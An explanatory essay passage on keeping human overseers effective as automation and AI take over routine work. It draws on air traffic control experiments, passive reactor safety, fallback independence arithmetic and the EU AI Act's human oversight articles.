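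Another option is to always leave the action to the person. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes people operating a simulated robot arm after hours of practice with automation that worked perfectly. Some steered the arm along a line drawn by the computer, while others had an autopilot that followed the line. When the line led into a table, the people who had been steering coped better. But the autopilot did better when the line was correct, so keeping people in control somewhat lowers performance when the automation is working properly.

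### Showing what the machine is working with

Wickens hopes that transparency can avoid this trade-off. A transparent system shows what it is doing and why, or displays the data it is using. Operators can then follow the process without doing the machine's work.

He describes tests with 48 people who had air traffic control experience. A computer recommended ways to keep aircraft apart, and its advice was perfect for several rounds. Then it proposed a manoeuvre that would have brought two aircraft too close together. Half the participants had an extra display that showed the aircraft's heights and paths from the side, which their ordinary radar screen did not. They handled this first bad recommendation much better than the other participants did, and answered more questions about the traffic correctly. The display also slightly improved routine performance.

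This is good evidence that a display can reduce out-of-the-loop problems when people have the skill to act on what they see. The display can't replace that skill, because a controller who has forgotten how to separate aircraft won't know what to do about a conflict even after seeing it clearly.

The content of the display matters too. These participants could check the program's recommendation against the aircraft's positions, which did not come from the program. A display that only repeated an AI agent's account of its work would not allow such an independent check.

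### Doing without a human rescuer

If a system can reach a safe state by itself, operators' lack of practice matters much less. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to cool itself using gravity, natural circulation and stored water for 72 hours after the accidents it was built to withstand, without operator action or outside power. Such designs are most attractive for failures that even a well-practised person would be too slow to handle, such as a car leaving its lane with half a second's warning.

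The fallback has to be independent of the system it rescues. Suppose the main system fails on one mission in 100, and the fallback fails one time in 100 when needed. If the two fail independently, about 1 mission in 10,000 ends badly. But if 5% of the main system's failures also disable the fallback, perhaps because both use the same sensor, the figure is

0.01 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 6 in 10,000

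A person who recovers from 90% of the main system's failures would leave 10 in 10,000 unrecovered, and one who recovers from 95% would leave 5. The imperfect fallback is therefore better than the first person but slightly worse than the second. Making the fallback more independent of the main system could help more than giving either person another training course.

Even a good fallback usually only delays the work people have to do. After 72 hours somebody has to replenish the reactor's cooling water, and later somebody has to decide whether the plant can restart. People also have to handle the failures that designers missed, which are now rarer and stranger. An organisation that still relies on its staff for those failures has to pay for them to practise, even if the fallback makes practice look unnecessary.

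### People who supervise AI

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring, credit and medicine. Article 14 requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions,
- remain aware of automation bias,
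- interpret the output correctly, and reject or override it,
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together the articles cover detection, part of diagnosis, and intervention, but they don't require overseers to be able to repair what the system has altered.

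Gan and Gan point out that the Act also doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent while AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could manage if part of the system were unavailable. A fixed number of hours, as in the reactor rule, would hardly suit both a radiologist and a recruiter. But without some test of unaided performance, an employer might offer a years-old training certificate as proof of competence.

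These duties do not apply yet. An amending law has moved their start date to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

There is little direct evidence on how to preserve the skills of people who supervise AI. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI, yet their unaided detection rate fell. This suggests that doing some work without AI may not be enough, although the decline may have had causes that more practice would not have changed.

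A software firm could try having reviewers check one change in 50 on their own before they see the AI's verdict. If a review takes 10 minutes with AI and 40 without, this raises the average time by 6%, from 10 minutes to 10.6. The firm could include some known faults and count how many the reviewers find, so that these reviews test their skill as well as giving them practice. It is unknown whether one review in 50 is enough to maintain the skill. Reviewers would probably get much less practice from quickly checking a verdict they have already read.

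Gan and Gan's model gives a rough idea of what a reserve of skill might cost. In their illustration, the organisation with the best checker could ensure that its staff detected at least half of all errors during any interruption by spending about 15% more than its cheapest plan would cost.

They also describe a measure that needs no extra skill. If reviewers become more suspicious when the best checker first fails, and wrongly query 20% of sound work instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%. A manager may be able to tolerate four times as many false alarms during a short interruption, but the measure works only if staff know that the checker has stopped working.
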